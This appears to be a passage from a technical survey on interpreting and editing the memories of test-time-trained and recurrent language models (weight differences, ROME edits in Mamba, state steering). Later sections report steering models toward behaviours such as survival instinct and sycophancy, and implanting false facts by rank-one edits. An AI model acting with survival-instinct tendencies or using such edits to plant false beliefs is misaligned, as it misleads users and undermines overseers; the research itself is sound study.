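Suppose the memory network's last layer is linear, so that f(x) = W φ(x), where φ(x) is the output of the earlier layers. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, prove that a gradient step on one token then adds a single outer product to W. After t tokens, the total change is

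Wₜ − W₀ = Σᵢ gᵢ φᵢ(kᵢ)ᵀ

The address φᵢ(kᵢ) is the key after it has passed through the earlier layers as they stood at token i. The stored vector gᵢ is the step size times a correction determined by the loss. This correction is vᵢ − f(kᵢ) for squared error and vᵢ for LaCT's objective. A step on a chunk adds one product of stored vector and address for each token in the chunk.

When a memory is trained with squared error, the difference between its weights before and after use contains only what the starting weights W₀ got wrong. If W₀ already returns half of the right value for a key, a full-strength write stores the other half. Reading the difference alone would then give a vector of half the right length. If W₀ had returned an unrelated vector, the result would also point in the wrong direction. To recover the full value, an inspector has to add what W₀ returns for that key.

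W₀ is easy to get because it comes with the model and is the same for every text. *ParaTTT* (Loo, Tumma and colleagues, 2026) stores each weight as W₀ plus a change that starts at zero for every text, so a saved state is already the difference from W₀. *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (Ouyang, Cai and Hu, 2026) writes into existing MLP layers of ordinary transformers and restores the original weights after each prompt. A service could instead keep the changed weights for the next session.

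No published study appears to have taken this weight difference from a language model and worked out what it contains. Related experiments suggest how informative its size, singular vectors and responses to test keys would be, and what restoring the old weights could reveal.

### What the difference could reveal

The size of the change in the weights is the easiest difference to measure and probably the least informative. A delta-rule memory barely changes on input it can already predict. LaCT rescales its weights after every update, which limits the size of the change however much text the model reads. It can also orthogonalise each update, which gives all the directions in the update about the same strength, so a large error and a small one may move the weights equally far.

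*DeltaTTT* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a before-and-after comparison on language models. Li and colleagues ran one text of 32,000 tokens through models with about half a billion parameters, saved the keys and values, and measured how well the initial and final memories predicted the values from the keys. The final memory's squared error was 70.9% lower than the initial memory's for DeltaNet, 76.4% lower for a DeltaNet with learned starting weights, and 81.9% lower for their own two-layer design. They didn't look at individual associations or test the final memory on another text. Part of the improvement may come from patterns that many texts share.

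Singular vectors show the strongest directions in the difference. They need not match the pairs the layer stored, as with any sum of outer products, and repetition makes them harder to interpret. Ouyang and colleagues normally correct their write for how often each key direction occurs, a step called whitening. Without whitening, the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of long-context tasks fell from 59.7 to 12.6, far below the original model's 55.8. They explain that frequent or repeated keys then dominate the change. In an uncorrected sum, an association written 100 times is 100 times as strong as one written once, so the top singular vectors may describe line breaks, while a phone number appears only in much weaker ones. An inspector could estimate typical key frequencies from other texts and correct for them, but this is untested.

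To try a test key, an inspector passes the key for a candidate word through the memory with its old and its new weights, and subtracts:

f(k; Wₜ) − f(k; W₀)

If only the last layer has changed, this equals (Wₜ − W₀) φ(k), and the inspector can decode it like a readout from an ordinary memory matrix.

Restoring the old weights tests whether the model uses the change. The inspector lets the model read the text, restores W₀ in one memory layer and asks a question about the text. If the model can no longer answer, the answer probably depended on that layer's change. If it still can, the fact may also be stored in another layer or in the attention cache, which may have received it from the memory.

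Ouyang and colleagues' design suits this test. They compute a single weight change from the prompt, leave the prompt's cache unchanged, and use the changed weights only to generate the answer, so asking the same question with and without the change would isolate its effect. They instead report a comparison with the original released model, which lacks both the weight change and the extra training they gave their own model.

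### Hidden layers, momentum and rescaling

In TTT-MLP and LaCT, the earlier layers of the memory change as well. Loo and colleagues write each layer's change as a sum of outer products that the decay gates shrink over time. But in a hidden layer, the stored vector is an error signal passed back from the last layer. It describes how the hidden units should change to move the output closer to the value, so an inspector can't look it up among the value vectors of words.

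Changes in the hidden layers also change the address each key maps to. Suppose the hidden layers mapped the key for "Beijing" to (1, 0) when the layer wrote the entry, but map the same key to (0.6, 0.8) by the end of the text. Reading with "Beijing" then returns 0.6 times the original entry, plus 0.8 times whatever the layer stored along the second direction. To read the entry cleanly, the inspector needs the hidden layers as they were when it was written.

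A developer could avoid the moving addresses by fixing the hidden layers. Liu and colleagues tried this on a LaCT language model with 760 million parameters, and its perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. In *Modular TTT*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2026) likewise found that deeper memory networks tended to hurt performance, although a single nonlinearity helped.

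Li and colleagues did benefit from a second layer, but they train it in a way that is easier to inspect. Each layer gets its own delta rule, and both learn to predict the value vector itself:

A ← A + α (v − A k) kᵀ

B ← B + β (v − B h) hᵀ

Here h is the first layer's prediction after a nonlinearity. Both matrices therefore store corrections in value coordinates, and neither needs a back-propagated error. With LaCT's overall layout, this design retrieved 50.5% of planted sentences in long texts, compared with 40.5% for a single layer with learned starting weights. The address h still changes as the model processes the text, but an inspector could read the first layer's change as an ordinary memory matrix.

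Momentum spreads each write over several steps. If each step repeats half of the previous one, a token's outer product has weight 1 when it arrives, 1.5 one step later, 1.75 the step after that, and eventually almost 2. Comparing the weights just before and just after a paragraph therefore picks up delayed contributions from earlier text and misses part of what the paragraph will eventually add. Momentum's running total is part of the recurrent state, so the inspector has to save it too. If the inspector restores the old weights but not the old running total, the next update will start adding the deleted text back.

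Decay can make the weights differ before and after use even when the text has added nothing to them. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) splits the weights at the end of a chunk into three parts: the starting weights W₀ after decay, the momentum carried over from earlier chunks, and the new gradients. If the decay gates multiply to 0.5, subtracting W₀ leaves −0.5 W₀ in the difference, which could easily be larger than the text's contribution. Subtracting 0.5 W₀ instead removes this term. ParaTTT avoids the problem because it applies decay only to the change from W₀.

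LaCT's rescaling and orthogonalisation are harder to undo. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling means the final weights are no longer a simple sum, because each rescaling affects everything stored so far. They treat orthogonalisation less carefully, applying it to each token's outer product separately and adding the results. This is valid only for a linear operation, and orthogonalisation isn't linear, since doubling an update leaves the result unchanged. The sum-of-outer-products formula is therefore only approximate for the full LaCT design. Orthogonalisation also matters for performance, since removing it raised perplexity from 15.97 to 16.80, the largest increase in their series of simplifications.

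### The case against key-value storage

All of these readings assume that the memory stores values under keys and retrieves them with queries, but Liu and colleagues argue that it doesn't. Their evidence comes from two LaCT models, a language model and one that draws a scene from new angles, and from ViTTT, an image classifier with a similar memory.

In the first experiment, pretrained LaCT models took more gradient steps during use. The inner loss fell, so by that measure the memory fitted its keys and values better, but performance on both language and images got steadily worse.

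They also reversed the inner loop and trained models whose memory climbs the loss instead of descending it. In another variant, they read the memory with each token's key in place of its query. Neither change did much harm:

| | Language model perplexity (lower is better) | Quality of new views, in decibels (higher is better) | Image classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 16.43 | 25.94 | 79.34% |
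| Gradient ascent | 16.19 | 25.85 | 79.61% |
| Keys in place of queries | 16.18 | 25.95 | 79.18% |

Finally, they plotted the scene-drawing model's queries and keys, which lay in different regions. They argue that if the memory network learns only from keys, queries from a different region should not retrieve anything reliably.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the inner loop is a learned form of linear attention, which mixes features of the text without memorising key-value pairs. The effective key is φᵢ(kᵢ), the effective value is gᵢ, and the effective query is the current query after it passes through the updated hidden layers. This explains all four results. Extra steps change the operation that the slow weights were trained with. Gradient ascent flips the sign of gᵢ, and training can compensate. Queries and keys pass through the hidden layers at different stages, so they need not be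 similar and can even be the same vector.

### How far the evidence goes

The gradient-ascent result is the most striking, but it is also the weakest evidence against the idea that these layers act as memories. LaCT and ViTTT both use the inner-product objective, for which ascent with the value v is the same as descent with −v. Liu and colleagues retrained the ascent models from scratch, so the slow weights could learn to correct for the reversed sign, and the layer would still have stored the information in v.

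The test would be harsher with squared error. If β is the write strength and the key has length one, reading after a gradient ascent step returns (1 + β) times the old content minus β times the new value. At full strength (β = 1), the old content doubles each time the key repeats. The result for LaCT is therefore weak evidence about memories that use the delta rule.

Replacing queries with keys is also compatible with retrieval. Ba and colleagues' 2016 network wrote and read with the same kind of vector and had good recall. Liu and colleagues don't say whether they retrained the models for this test. If they did, the slow weights could have learned vectors that work as both keys and queries.

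Perplexity is also a poor measure here because it averages over all tokens, and most of them don't depend on a distant fact. Tandon and colleagues trained a LaCT-style model that read its memory with keys and the old weights. Its loss was 2.819, compared with 2.818 for the standard version. But a model with the same attention window and no such memory had a loss of 2.827, so the memory lowered the loss by only 0.009. With so little room for improvement, the loss can't show whether the model retrieves rare facts. Asking the model to recall sentences planted beyond the attention window would test this directly, but Liu and colleagues report only perplexity for their language models.

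The experiment with extra steps also has a narrower explanation, which Liu and colleagues accept. The slow weights had been trained with a different number of steps. Loo and colleagues saw something similar with a procedure that approximates the exact inner loop more accurately with each round. A model trained with two rounds gradually got worse when they gave it more. LaCT's inner loss also doesn't measure accurate recall, since returning ten times the right value gives a lower loss than returning the value itself.

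The plot of queries and keys is even weaker evidence, because it covers only the image model and uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort the distances between groups.

Linear attention stores outer products, and Liu and colleagues' formula for the final weights has an address and a stored vector for every token. They refute the idea that the memory is a dictionary that maps each k to its v and improves as the inner loss falls, but the text may still be in the weights under the effective keys.

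Nobody seems to have repeated their experiments with recall tests, but some later results are relevant to the dispute. Tang and colleagues found that squared error and the inner product work about equally well as inner objectives, which fits the view that exact reconstruction isn't essential. Li and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues' finding on fit, but the three designs they measured before and after use rank in the same order on fit and on finding planted sentences. Those models were trained with the same update rules they used when tested, whereas Liu and colleagues changed the number of steps after training. Three models are too few to settle whether better fit generally means better recall.

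### Asking the memory instead of probing it

Test keys may still be the wrong probe, even if the memory stores the text. The model reads with queries, and a test key might go to a part of the memory that the model never reads. An inspector should therefore collect the queries the model produces for real questions and pass those through the updated network. The sign of the output also matters, because a successful read in an ascent-trained LaCT returns −v, so a search for the closest value vector could rank the right word last.

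Asking the model a question in plain language avoids having to choose vectors. In *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, Kim and Kothari (2026) did this during training, using a disposable copy of the state so that neither the question nor the answer entered the original memory. Their models read a log of events in a simulated world, then had to answer questions about facts from at least 4,096 tokens earlier. Some facts had changed in the meantime, such as when someone moved a key from the pantry to the bedroom, and the model had to give the latest version.

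After this training, a LaCT model found 88.9% of sentences planted in texts of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, up from 87.4% after training on the event logs alone. A plain DeltaNet, which has no attention layers, improved from 80.2% to 83.5%. The DeltaNet result is better evidence that the memory itself can hold usable facts, because LaCT's attention window could have supplied some of the answers. Because Kim and Kothari trained the slow weights, the scores don't show how well the same questions would work on a model without this training.

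An auditor could combine these questions with the weight swap by testing each one on two copies of the model, one with the final memory and one with W₀. Both copies should have an empty attention cache. If only the copy with the final memory answers correctly, the fact was probably in the changed weights. A wrong answer from both is less informative, because the memory may hold the fact in a form that this question doesn't retrieve.

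### Describing the change in words

An inspector who doesn't know what to ask would want a general description of the change. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) presents a way to get one for ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned many copies of a model in known ways, then trained an adapter, a small set of added weights, that makes a changed model describe how it differs from the original. An inspector can then add the same adapter to a compatible model whose change is unknown. In their tests, models reported hidden behaviours and summarised knowledge gained in fine-tuning.

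No published work appears to have applied this to a test-time-trained memory, but training examples would be easy to produce. A researcher could run the model on thousands of texts, save the weight change from each, and train an adapter that makes the changed model summarize the text. TTT-E2E would be the natural model to try first, because its updates change ordinary MLP layers through next-token prediction, much as fine-tuning does. With LaCT, the adapter would have to learn to use a memory that the model reads with its own queries.

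The researcher would need to clear the attention cache before asking for a description, or the model might summarise text still in the cache. The adapter could also guess, as a text decoder can, so it would need similar controls, with runs on W₀ and on the weight change from an unrelated text. Even an accurate summary could leave out a password that appeared only once.

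## Locating and editing facts in Mamba's trained weights

A recurrent state holds what a model has read in the current text. If someone asks Mamba where the Eiffel Tower is and the text hasn't mentioned Paris, the answer has to come from the trained weights. Researchers can also locate and edit facts in these weights, using methods first developed for transformers.

Facts in the prompt and facts in the trained weights depend on partly different layers. Zeng and colleagues removed the top eight of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 layers. The model retained 94% of its above-chance accuracy at looking up a value in the prompt, but only 47% on six tests of general knowledge and common sense. The ability to look up a value appeared abruptly at layer 19, an attention layer, while general knowledge improved gradually with depth.

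### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, traced facts in GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. They ran it three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", and the model usually loses the answer.
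3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved vector, at one token and one layer.

If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored vector carried information needed for the answer. Averaged over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Meng and colleagues call this region the early site. Restoring vectors at the late site, near the top of the model at the end of the prompt, also worked, but this is less surprising because the model has nearly finished computing its answer there.

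At the early site, MLP layer outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention layer outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers recall facts about a subject once the model has read the subject's full name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

### Rank-one model editing

To test this explanation, they tried to change a fact by editing one MLP matrix W. Their method, rank-one model editing (ROME), treats W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key k′ is the vector that enters W at the last token of the subject's name, averaged over several texts that end with that name. Gradient descent finds a value v′ that makes the model give the new answer while changing its description of the subject as little as possible. The edit is then

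W′ = W + (v′ − W k′) (C⁻¹k′)ᵀ / (k′ᵀ C⁻¹ k′)

Multiplying the edited matrix W′ by k′ gives exactly v′. The matrix C records how strongly keys from ordinary text point in each direction. If C is the identity and k′ has length one, the formula becomes W + (v′ − W k′) k′ᵀ, which is a full-strength delta-rule write. ROME therefore makes the same kind of change to slow weights that DeltaNet makes to its fast weights at every token.

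C reduces the edit's effect along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Suppose k′ = (1, 1) and C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, so ordinary keys are stronger along the first channel. The edit then adds the correction v′ − W k′ to W's two columns, scaled by 0.2 and 0.8. For an unrelated input (1, 0), the output changes by 0.2 of the correction, whereas without C it would change by 0.5.

Meng and colleagues scored the edits on CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements they built for this purpose. Success means the edited model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Generalization applies the same test to paraphrases, and specificity measures whether similar subjects keep their own answers. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so one low score lowers it sharply.

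| | Success | Generalization | Specificity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 30.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuned on the new fact | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | 65.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 89.2 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters), ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 | 91.5 |

These scores are for single edits. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) notes that applying many ROME edits in sequence degrades a model. According to *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), an edit that works on its original prompt can also fail when users ask natural questions or the model writes freely. The edits work in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle doesn't change what it says about the landmarks of Seattle.

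### Where Mamba recalls a fact

Mamba-1 has no MLP layers, so it wasn't clear where such an edit should go. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with Pythia, a transformer of the same size. Each Mamba layer has three large projection matrices. W_a feeds the convolution and the recurrence, W_g feeds the output gate, and W_o produces what the layer adds to the residual stream:

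layer output = W_o (y ⊙ g)

Here y is the readout from the recurrence and g is the gate.

Sharma and colleagues corrupted the prompt by swapping the subject instead of adding noise, which keeps the inputs natural. For example, they replaced Michael Jordan with Pelé in a question about which sport he played. They then measured how much of the right answer's lost probability each restored vector recovered. If that probability is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after restoration, the vector recovered half of the loss.

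Across 400 facts, restoring Mamba's residual stream helped recover the correct answer at the same two sites as in GPT-2: the last subject token in early and middle layers, and the end of the prompt in later layers. The readout y mattered only at the late site, much as attention does in a transformer.

Unlike Pythia's MLP layers, no part of the Mamba layer had effects only at the early site. The gate came closest, but its effects were weak. The layer's full output had strong effects at both sites, so Mamba doesn't separate recalling a fact from moving it as cleanly as a transformer does.

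Sharma and colleagues also restored a residual vector at the last subject token while holding one component at its corrupted values. Up to about layer 27, holding the layer's output this way weakened the restoration's effect most, followed by the gate and then the readout. This order partly follows from the test, because the gate and readout both act through the output. To isolate the effect of W_o, they subtracted the separate effects of the gate and readout from the output's effect, and much of the early effect remained. However, the layer multiplies the readout by the gate, so their separate effects may not sum to their combined effect.

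### Which matrices accept edits

Sharma and colleagues then applied ROME to each of the three matrices at every layer, using the first 2,000 CounterFact examples. All three accepted edits with high overall scores across a range of early and middle layers. They plotted the scores layer by layer, and the curves differed between the matrices:

| Matrix | Where edits worked | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
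| W_a, into the recurrence | Early to middle layers | Poor generalization in the earliest layers |
| W_g, into the gate | Early to middle layers, including the earliest | Success and generalization fell suddenly at some middle layers; generalization dropped after about layer 43 |
| W_o, out of the layer | Early to middle layers, including the earliest | Generalization dropped after about layer 43 |

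Editing W_o gave the best overall results. These edits generalized better than edits to the other matrices, and their specificity was competitive. In this respect, W_o resembles the MLP matrix that researchers edit in a transformer, although W_o also carries the output of the recurrence.

### Decoding a relation with one linear map

Sharma and colleagues also asked how the model gets from a subject to an answer. For one relation, such as a country's capital, they replaced the rest of the model's computation with a linear formula:

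F(x) ≈ β J x + b

Here x is the vector at the end of the subject's name, J is the average derivative of the output with respect to x, b is an average offset, and β is a scaling factor. The researchers calculated J and b from five examples and checked whether the formula gave the right answers for other subjects.

One linear map per relation decoded facts correctly more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. In both models, this method failed on relations with many possible answers. The similar results suggest that neither architecture stores all its facts in a form that such maps can decode.

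### Blocking the path between tokens

In a transformer, setting one attention weight to zero blocks the direct path between two tokens in that head. In Mamba, researchers can remove the corresponding entry from the implicit attention matrix, but the short convolution also carries information about each token into the next three positions. When Sharma and colleagues removed only that entry, the model could often still use the token they meant to block.

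They therefore blocked a token's path to all later tokens by replacing the vector entering the convolution at that token with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. Across 700 facts, blocking the words outside the subject's name in early and middle layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to half. Blocking the subject's tokens also lowered it in the early layers, where the model assembles the name, and again at layers 43 to 48, where the model appears to send what it has recalled to the end of the prompt. Blocking only the last subject token lowered it most around layers 20 and 21.

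In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) returned to removing individual entries. They used 672 facts that all their main models knew and blocked only the direct path from chosen tokens to the last token, in nine layers at a time. In Mamba-1, Mamba-2, Falcon Mamba, GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, blocking the path from the subject's tokens hurt predictions most in layers somewhat past the middle of the network.

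Other paths differed between the architectures. GPT-2 relied on the words that state the relation, such as "is owned by", in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models relied on them in later layers. Only the transformers depended on the first token of the prompt.

Endy and colleagues present their results as evidence that blocking single paths is practical in Mamba. But their method doesn't stop information from leaking through the convolution, whose role they acknowledge leaving out. So it is good evidence that a path matters if blocking it makes the right answer less likely, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't matter if blocking it has no such effect.

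For reasons that remain unexplained, blocking the last token's path to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the right answer to nearly 1, no matter how low it had been. Falcon Mamba showed a similar rise.

Endy and colleagues also sorted each layer's channels by how fast they decay. Blocking the slowest-decaying third on the path from the subject to the last token did about as much damage as blocking them all, while blocking the fastest-decaying third did almost none. Even a fact stored in the trained weights seems to pass through the long-lasting part of the recurrent state before reaching the answer.

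### Facts read from the prompt

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (Ensign and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a task that the slow weights can't solve alone. In one prompt, three friends, "Isaac, Lucas and Lauren", go to an office. The second sentence stops after "Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to", and the model has to continue with "Lucas". A 48-layer Mamba with 370 million parameters got about 96% of such prompts right.

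Ensign and Garriga-Alonso searched for small sets of layers that could still do the task when they blocked every other layer from passing relevant information between tokens. Layers 15 and 39 appeared in every set they found, and layer 39 always contributed most. In that layer, the convolution moved each name one position forward, so the information about "Isaac" entered the recurrence at the comma after it.

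They then changed names at that point. For each name, they averaged the vectors entering the recurrence one token after it, then subtracted the average for one name and added the average for another. The model preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages were interchangeable among the first three name positions, but much less so with the fourth and fifth, where names appear for the second time. The edit changes what the layer writes but not the slow weights.

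Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not know why the shift happens. Arora and colleagues later saw a similar shift in small Mamba models that store key-value pairs. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) offers a possible reason. It describes a theoretical circuit in which the convolution joins each token to the one before it so that the recurrence can store the two as a pair. This shows that such a circuit can work, but not that the 370-million-parameter model learned it.

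Hybrid models retrieve exact facts from the prompt mostly through their attention layers. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B read a text, then discarded either the KV cache or the recurrent state. The models kept 64% to 98% of their retrieval accuracy with only the cache, and retrieved nothing with only the recurrent state. They still followed an instruction to answer in a particular language 70% to 80% as well with only the recurrent state as with both, but followed it about 1% of the time with only the cache.

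Discarding half of a model's memory puts it in an unnatural condition, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the state contained no facts. *The Key Handoff* (2026) reports that in four hybrids, the Mamba-2 layers after the last attention layer could retrieve where a person was from using their own memory. When the researchers swapped two people's places of origin in that memory, the answer moved toward the other place.

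These studies concern facts in the prompt, so they don't show where to edit a trained fact in a hybrid. In Qwen3.5, the MLP layers would be the natural place to try ROME first. Results from Mamba-1 may not carry over to other recurrent layers. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu traced the vectors that represent a task learned from examples mainly to attention and Mamba layers, but they suspect that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism.

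### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues found that edits generalized best in the middle layers and at the last subject token, and they took this as support for their tracing. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for individual facts. If tracing shows where a particular fact is, an edit to that fact should work best there.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine different layers. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in that model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

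ROME's high success rate could partly account for this. It averaged more than 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing did no better when they scored paraphrases and neighbouring subjects, or when they used other editing methods. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and restoring them from noisy input. Across all these variants, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

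Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute, so a fact needn't be in the edited layer. This fits later evidence that an edited model can still contain the old fact. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues trained a single mask over the edited weights of transformers. The mask reversed 80% of the edits in its training set and more than 70% of those in a test set, even though the edits concerned different facts.

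The Mamba results also suggest, though less directly, that tracing does not reliably show where to edit. The readout from the recurrence had strong effects only at the late site, yet edits to W_a, which feeds the recurrence, worked in early and middle layers. The gate's effects were the most concentrated on the subject, but W_o was the better matrix to edit. Tracing did predict some broad patterns, such as the drop in generalization in later layers. Sharma and colleagues compared only averages, so nobody knows whether tracing a particular fact in Mamba helps in choosing where to edit it.

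Sharma and colleagues suggested that left-to-right reading produces the early site, because the end of a name is the first point where the model can recognise the subject. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found the same site in models that fill in masked words instead of predicting the next one, so left-to-right prediction can't be the whole explanation.

### What an edit does to an existing state

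ROME changes slow weights, so an edit made mid-conversation leaves the existing recurrent state unchanged and affects only what the model computes afterward. This follows from the layer's equations. Published tests run the edited model on fresh prompts, so they don't cover mid-conversation edits.

Suppose a user mentions Emmanuel Macron, and someone then edits W_o in layer 20 so that the model treats him as the president of England. The model read his name before the edit, so the old weights added information about France to the residual stream, and the layers above wrote some of it to their states. If the user now asks "Which country does he lead?", the model may still answer "France" because of those states.

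If the user repeats the name, the edited layer adds information about England, and the later layers write that information too. Mamba adds the new content to whatever remains of the old, while a delta-rule layer could overwrite the old content if the key is the same.

Which states become out of date depends on which matrix is edited. W_g and W_o act after their own layer's recurrence, so if the model read the same text again after an edit to either in layer 20, only the states of the layers above would differ. An edit to W_a in layer 20 also changes what that layer writes, how fast its state decays and how the layer reads it, so the layer may misread content it stored before the edit.

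If the user wrote "Macron is the president of France", the model may also have stored what that sentence states, and running the text through the edited model would store it again. The edit and the text would then support different answers.

To update the state, the operator has to replay the conversation through the edited model. A server that reuses saved states also has to discard those it made before the edit. Checking one of those states against a log later requires the old weights, because the edited model may not reproduce it.

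## Changing the recurrent state directly

Editing the recurrent state affects only the conversation that continues from that state, unlike editing the slow weights, which affects every conversation. Researchers edit the state to find out what it does, to steer the model, or to adapt the model to a task.

### Why a state edit lasts

A token's residual vector exists only while the model processes that token, so editing it affects later tokens only through what the layers write to their states or caches. Editing a layer's state affects later tokens directly, because the layer starts processing the next token from the edited state.

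For a fixed text, any edit fades within its own layer in the same way as an added atom. In Gated DeltaNet, each later token multiplies it by Gₜ = αₜ (I − βₜ kₜ kₜᵀ), so after T more tokens an edit E has become

E G₁ G₂ ⋯ G_T

With a steady decay gate of 0.99, decay alone halves the edit in about 69 tokens. In Mamba-2, only the gates weaken it.

The text can still be affected after the edit itself has faded. The layers above read the edited state and write something different to their own states. If the edit makes the model generate a different word, every layer then reads that word.

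These layers also can't correct an edit as if it were an error. *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* (Chung, Choi and Kim, 2026) proves this for layers whose update is linear in the state, which include Mamba and the delta-rule layers. Suppose a layer tracks a light, with a state h of 1 for on and −1 for off. Flipping the switch twice must return each state to itself. The combined update for two flips has the form ah + b, so a must be 1 and b must be 0, and an edited state of 1.3 comes back as 1.3. An older recurrent network, whose update is nonlinear in the state, can pull it back to 1.

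The proof assumes that the layer preserves its states exactly, which a layer with decay doesn't do, so Chung and colleagues also added random noise to the states of small trained models. In two older designs, the noise shrank quickly and selectively. In Mamba and Mamba-3, it shrank only through general decay, which also weakens the stored content.

### Five kinds of edit

| Edit | New state | What the editor needs |
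|---|---|---|
| Add a pair | S + v kᵀ | A key and value in the layer's own coordinates |
| Remove a pair | S minus what is left of the pair's write | The original write and what happened to it since |
| Add a steering vector | S + cD, where D is a direction and c a strength | Usually two contrasting sets of example texts |
| Swap in a saved state | S′ | A state from the same model |
| Train a starting state | S₀ in place of zero | Examples of good answers |

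Learned atoms are a way of adding pairs, and lens directions are a kind of steering vector.

To replace a key's old value instead of adding to it, the editor can apply a full-strength delta-rule write, even in a Mamba-2 layer.

### Removing one fact

Suppose an operator wants to remove the first pair from the two-pair example. With additive storage, S has rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The obvious method is to project out the key:

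S (I − k₁ k₁ᵀ)

This clears everything along k₁, just as a full-strength delta-rule write with a value of zero would. The new rows are (0, 0) and (0, 0.8). Reading at k₁ now gives zero, but reading at k₂ gives (0, 0.64). The edit has weakened the second fact because k₂ overlaps with k₁.

If the operator has a log of the writes, they can subtract v₁ k₁ᵀ instead. The rows become (0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and reading at k₂ gives (0, 1), which is exactly v₂. Reading at k₁ gives (0, 0.6), the crosstalk from the second pair. An inspector who checks a removal by reading at the deleted key should therefore expect a nonzero readout. A readout of exactly zero may mean that the edit damaged other facts.

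With the delta rule, subtracting the original write no longer works, because the second write has already removed part of it:

| | Read at k₁ | Read at k₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, before removal | (1, 0.6) | (0.6, 1) |
| Additive, k₁ projected out | (0, 0) | (0, 0.64) |
| Additive, original write subtracted | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, before removal | (0.64, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Delta rule, k₁ projected out | (0, 0) | (−0.38, 0.64) |
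| Delta rule, original write subtracted | (−0.36, 0.6) | (−0.6, 1) |
| Delta rule, remainder of the write subtracted | (0, 0.6) | (0, 1) |

In the second-to-last row, the operator subtracts too much, which leaves a negative copy of the first fact in the second. The last row subtracts v₁ k₁ᵀ (I − k₂ k₂ᵀ), the part of the first write that remains after the second. In general, later tokens change a write in the same way they change an edit, so the operator has to multiply the write by G for each later token before subtracting it. Decay causes the same problem in an additive memory. If a gate of 0.5 were applied to the memory before the second write, subtracting the full first write would make the readout at k₂ (−0.3, 1).

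Removing a write cleanly therefore usually requires the later keys, write strengths and gates as well as the write itself. Removal can also bring back old content. For example, if "Thursday" had replaced "Monday" under the same key, undoing that write would restore "Monday".

Even a perfect removal clears the fact from only one head. To clear it from the rest of the model's memory, the operator would have to replay the conversation without that fact.

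### Steering with average states

Paulo and colleagues built steering vectors from the states of Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters and RWKV-5 with 7 billion, after fine-tuning both on chat data. They used multiple-choice questions with two answers, one of which showed a behaviour such as hallucination or survival instinct. They recorded the state at the answer letter and calculated

D = average state with the behaviour − average state without it

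They then added D to the state, usually multiplied by a number between −3 and 3. They also built vectors from the residual stream in the same way.

In Mamba, residual steering changed the probability of survival-instinct answers by up to 0.15, the largest change for any of the seven behaviours, but had little or no effect on sycophancy and refusal. These figures are for the best layer at each multiplier, so choosing a layer in advance would probably give smaller effects.

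State steering also changed both models' answers, and combining it with residual steering slightly increased the effect. But for every behaviour, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. For survival instinct in Mamba, where responses were irregular, the combination slightly lowered the response.

Paulo and colleagues suggest that residual steering already changes the state, so the state vector adds less than it would alone. This is plausible because a layer computes what it writes to the state from the residual stream, but they didn't test it. One test could measure how far residual steering moves the state along D. The two vectors may also overlap because they come from the same answers.

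They also steered stories about dogs by adding a vector to RWKV-5's state once, right before the response. A vector for French minus English produced a story in French. One for hate minus love produced sullen, unwelcoming dogs, and one for text-message style at double strength produced only "U ok?". They give no success rates for these examples. The French story also doesn't show that the edit itself lasted, because a model that has started in French is likely to continue in French.

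### Swapping and mixing saved states

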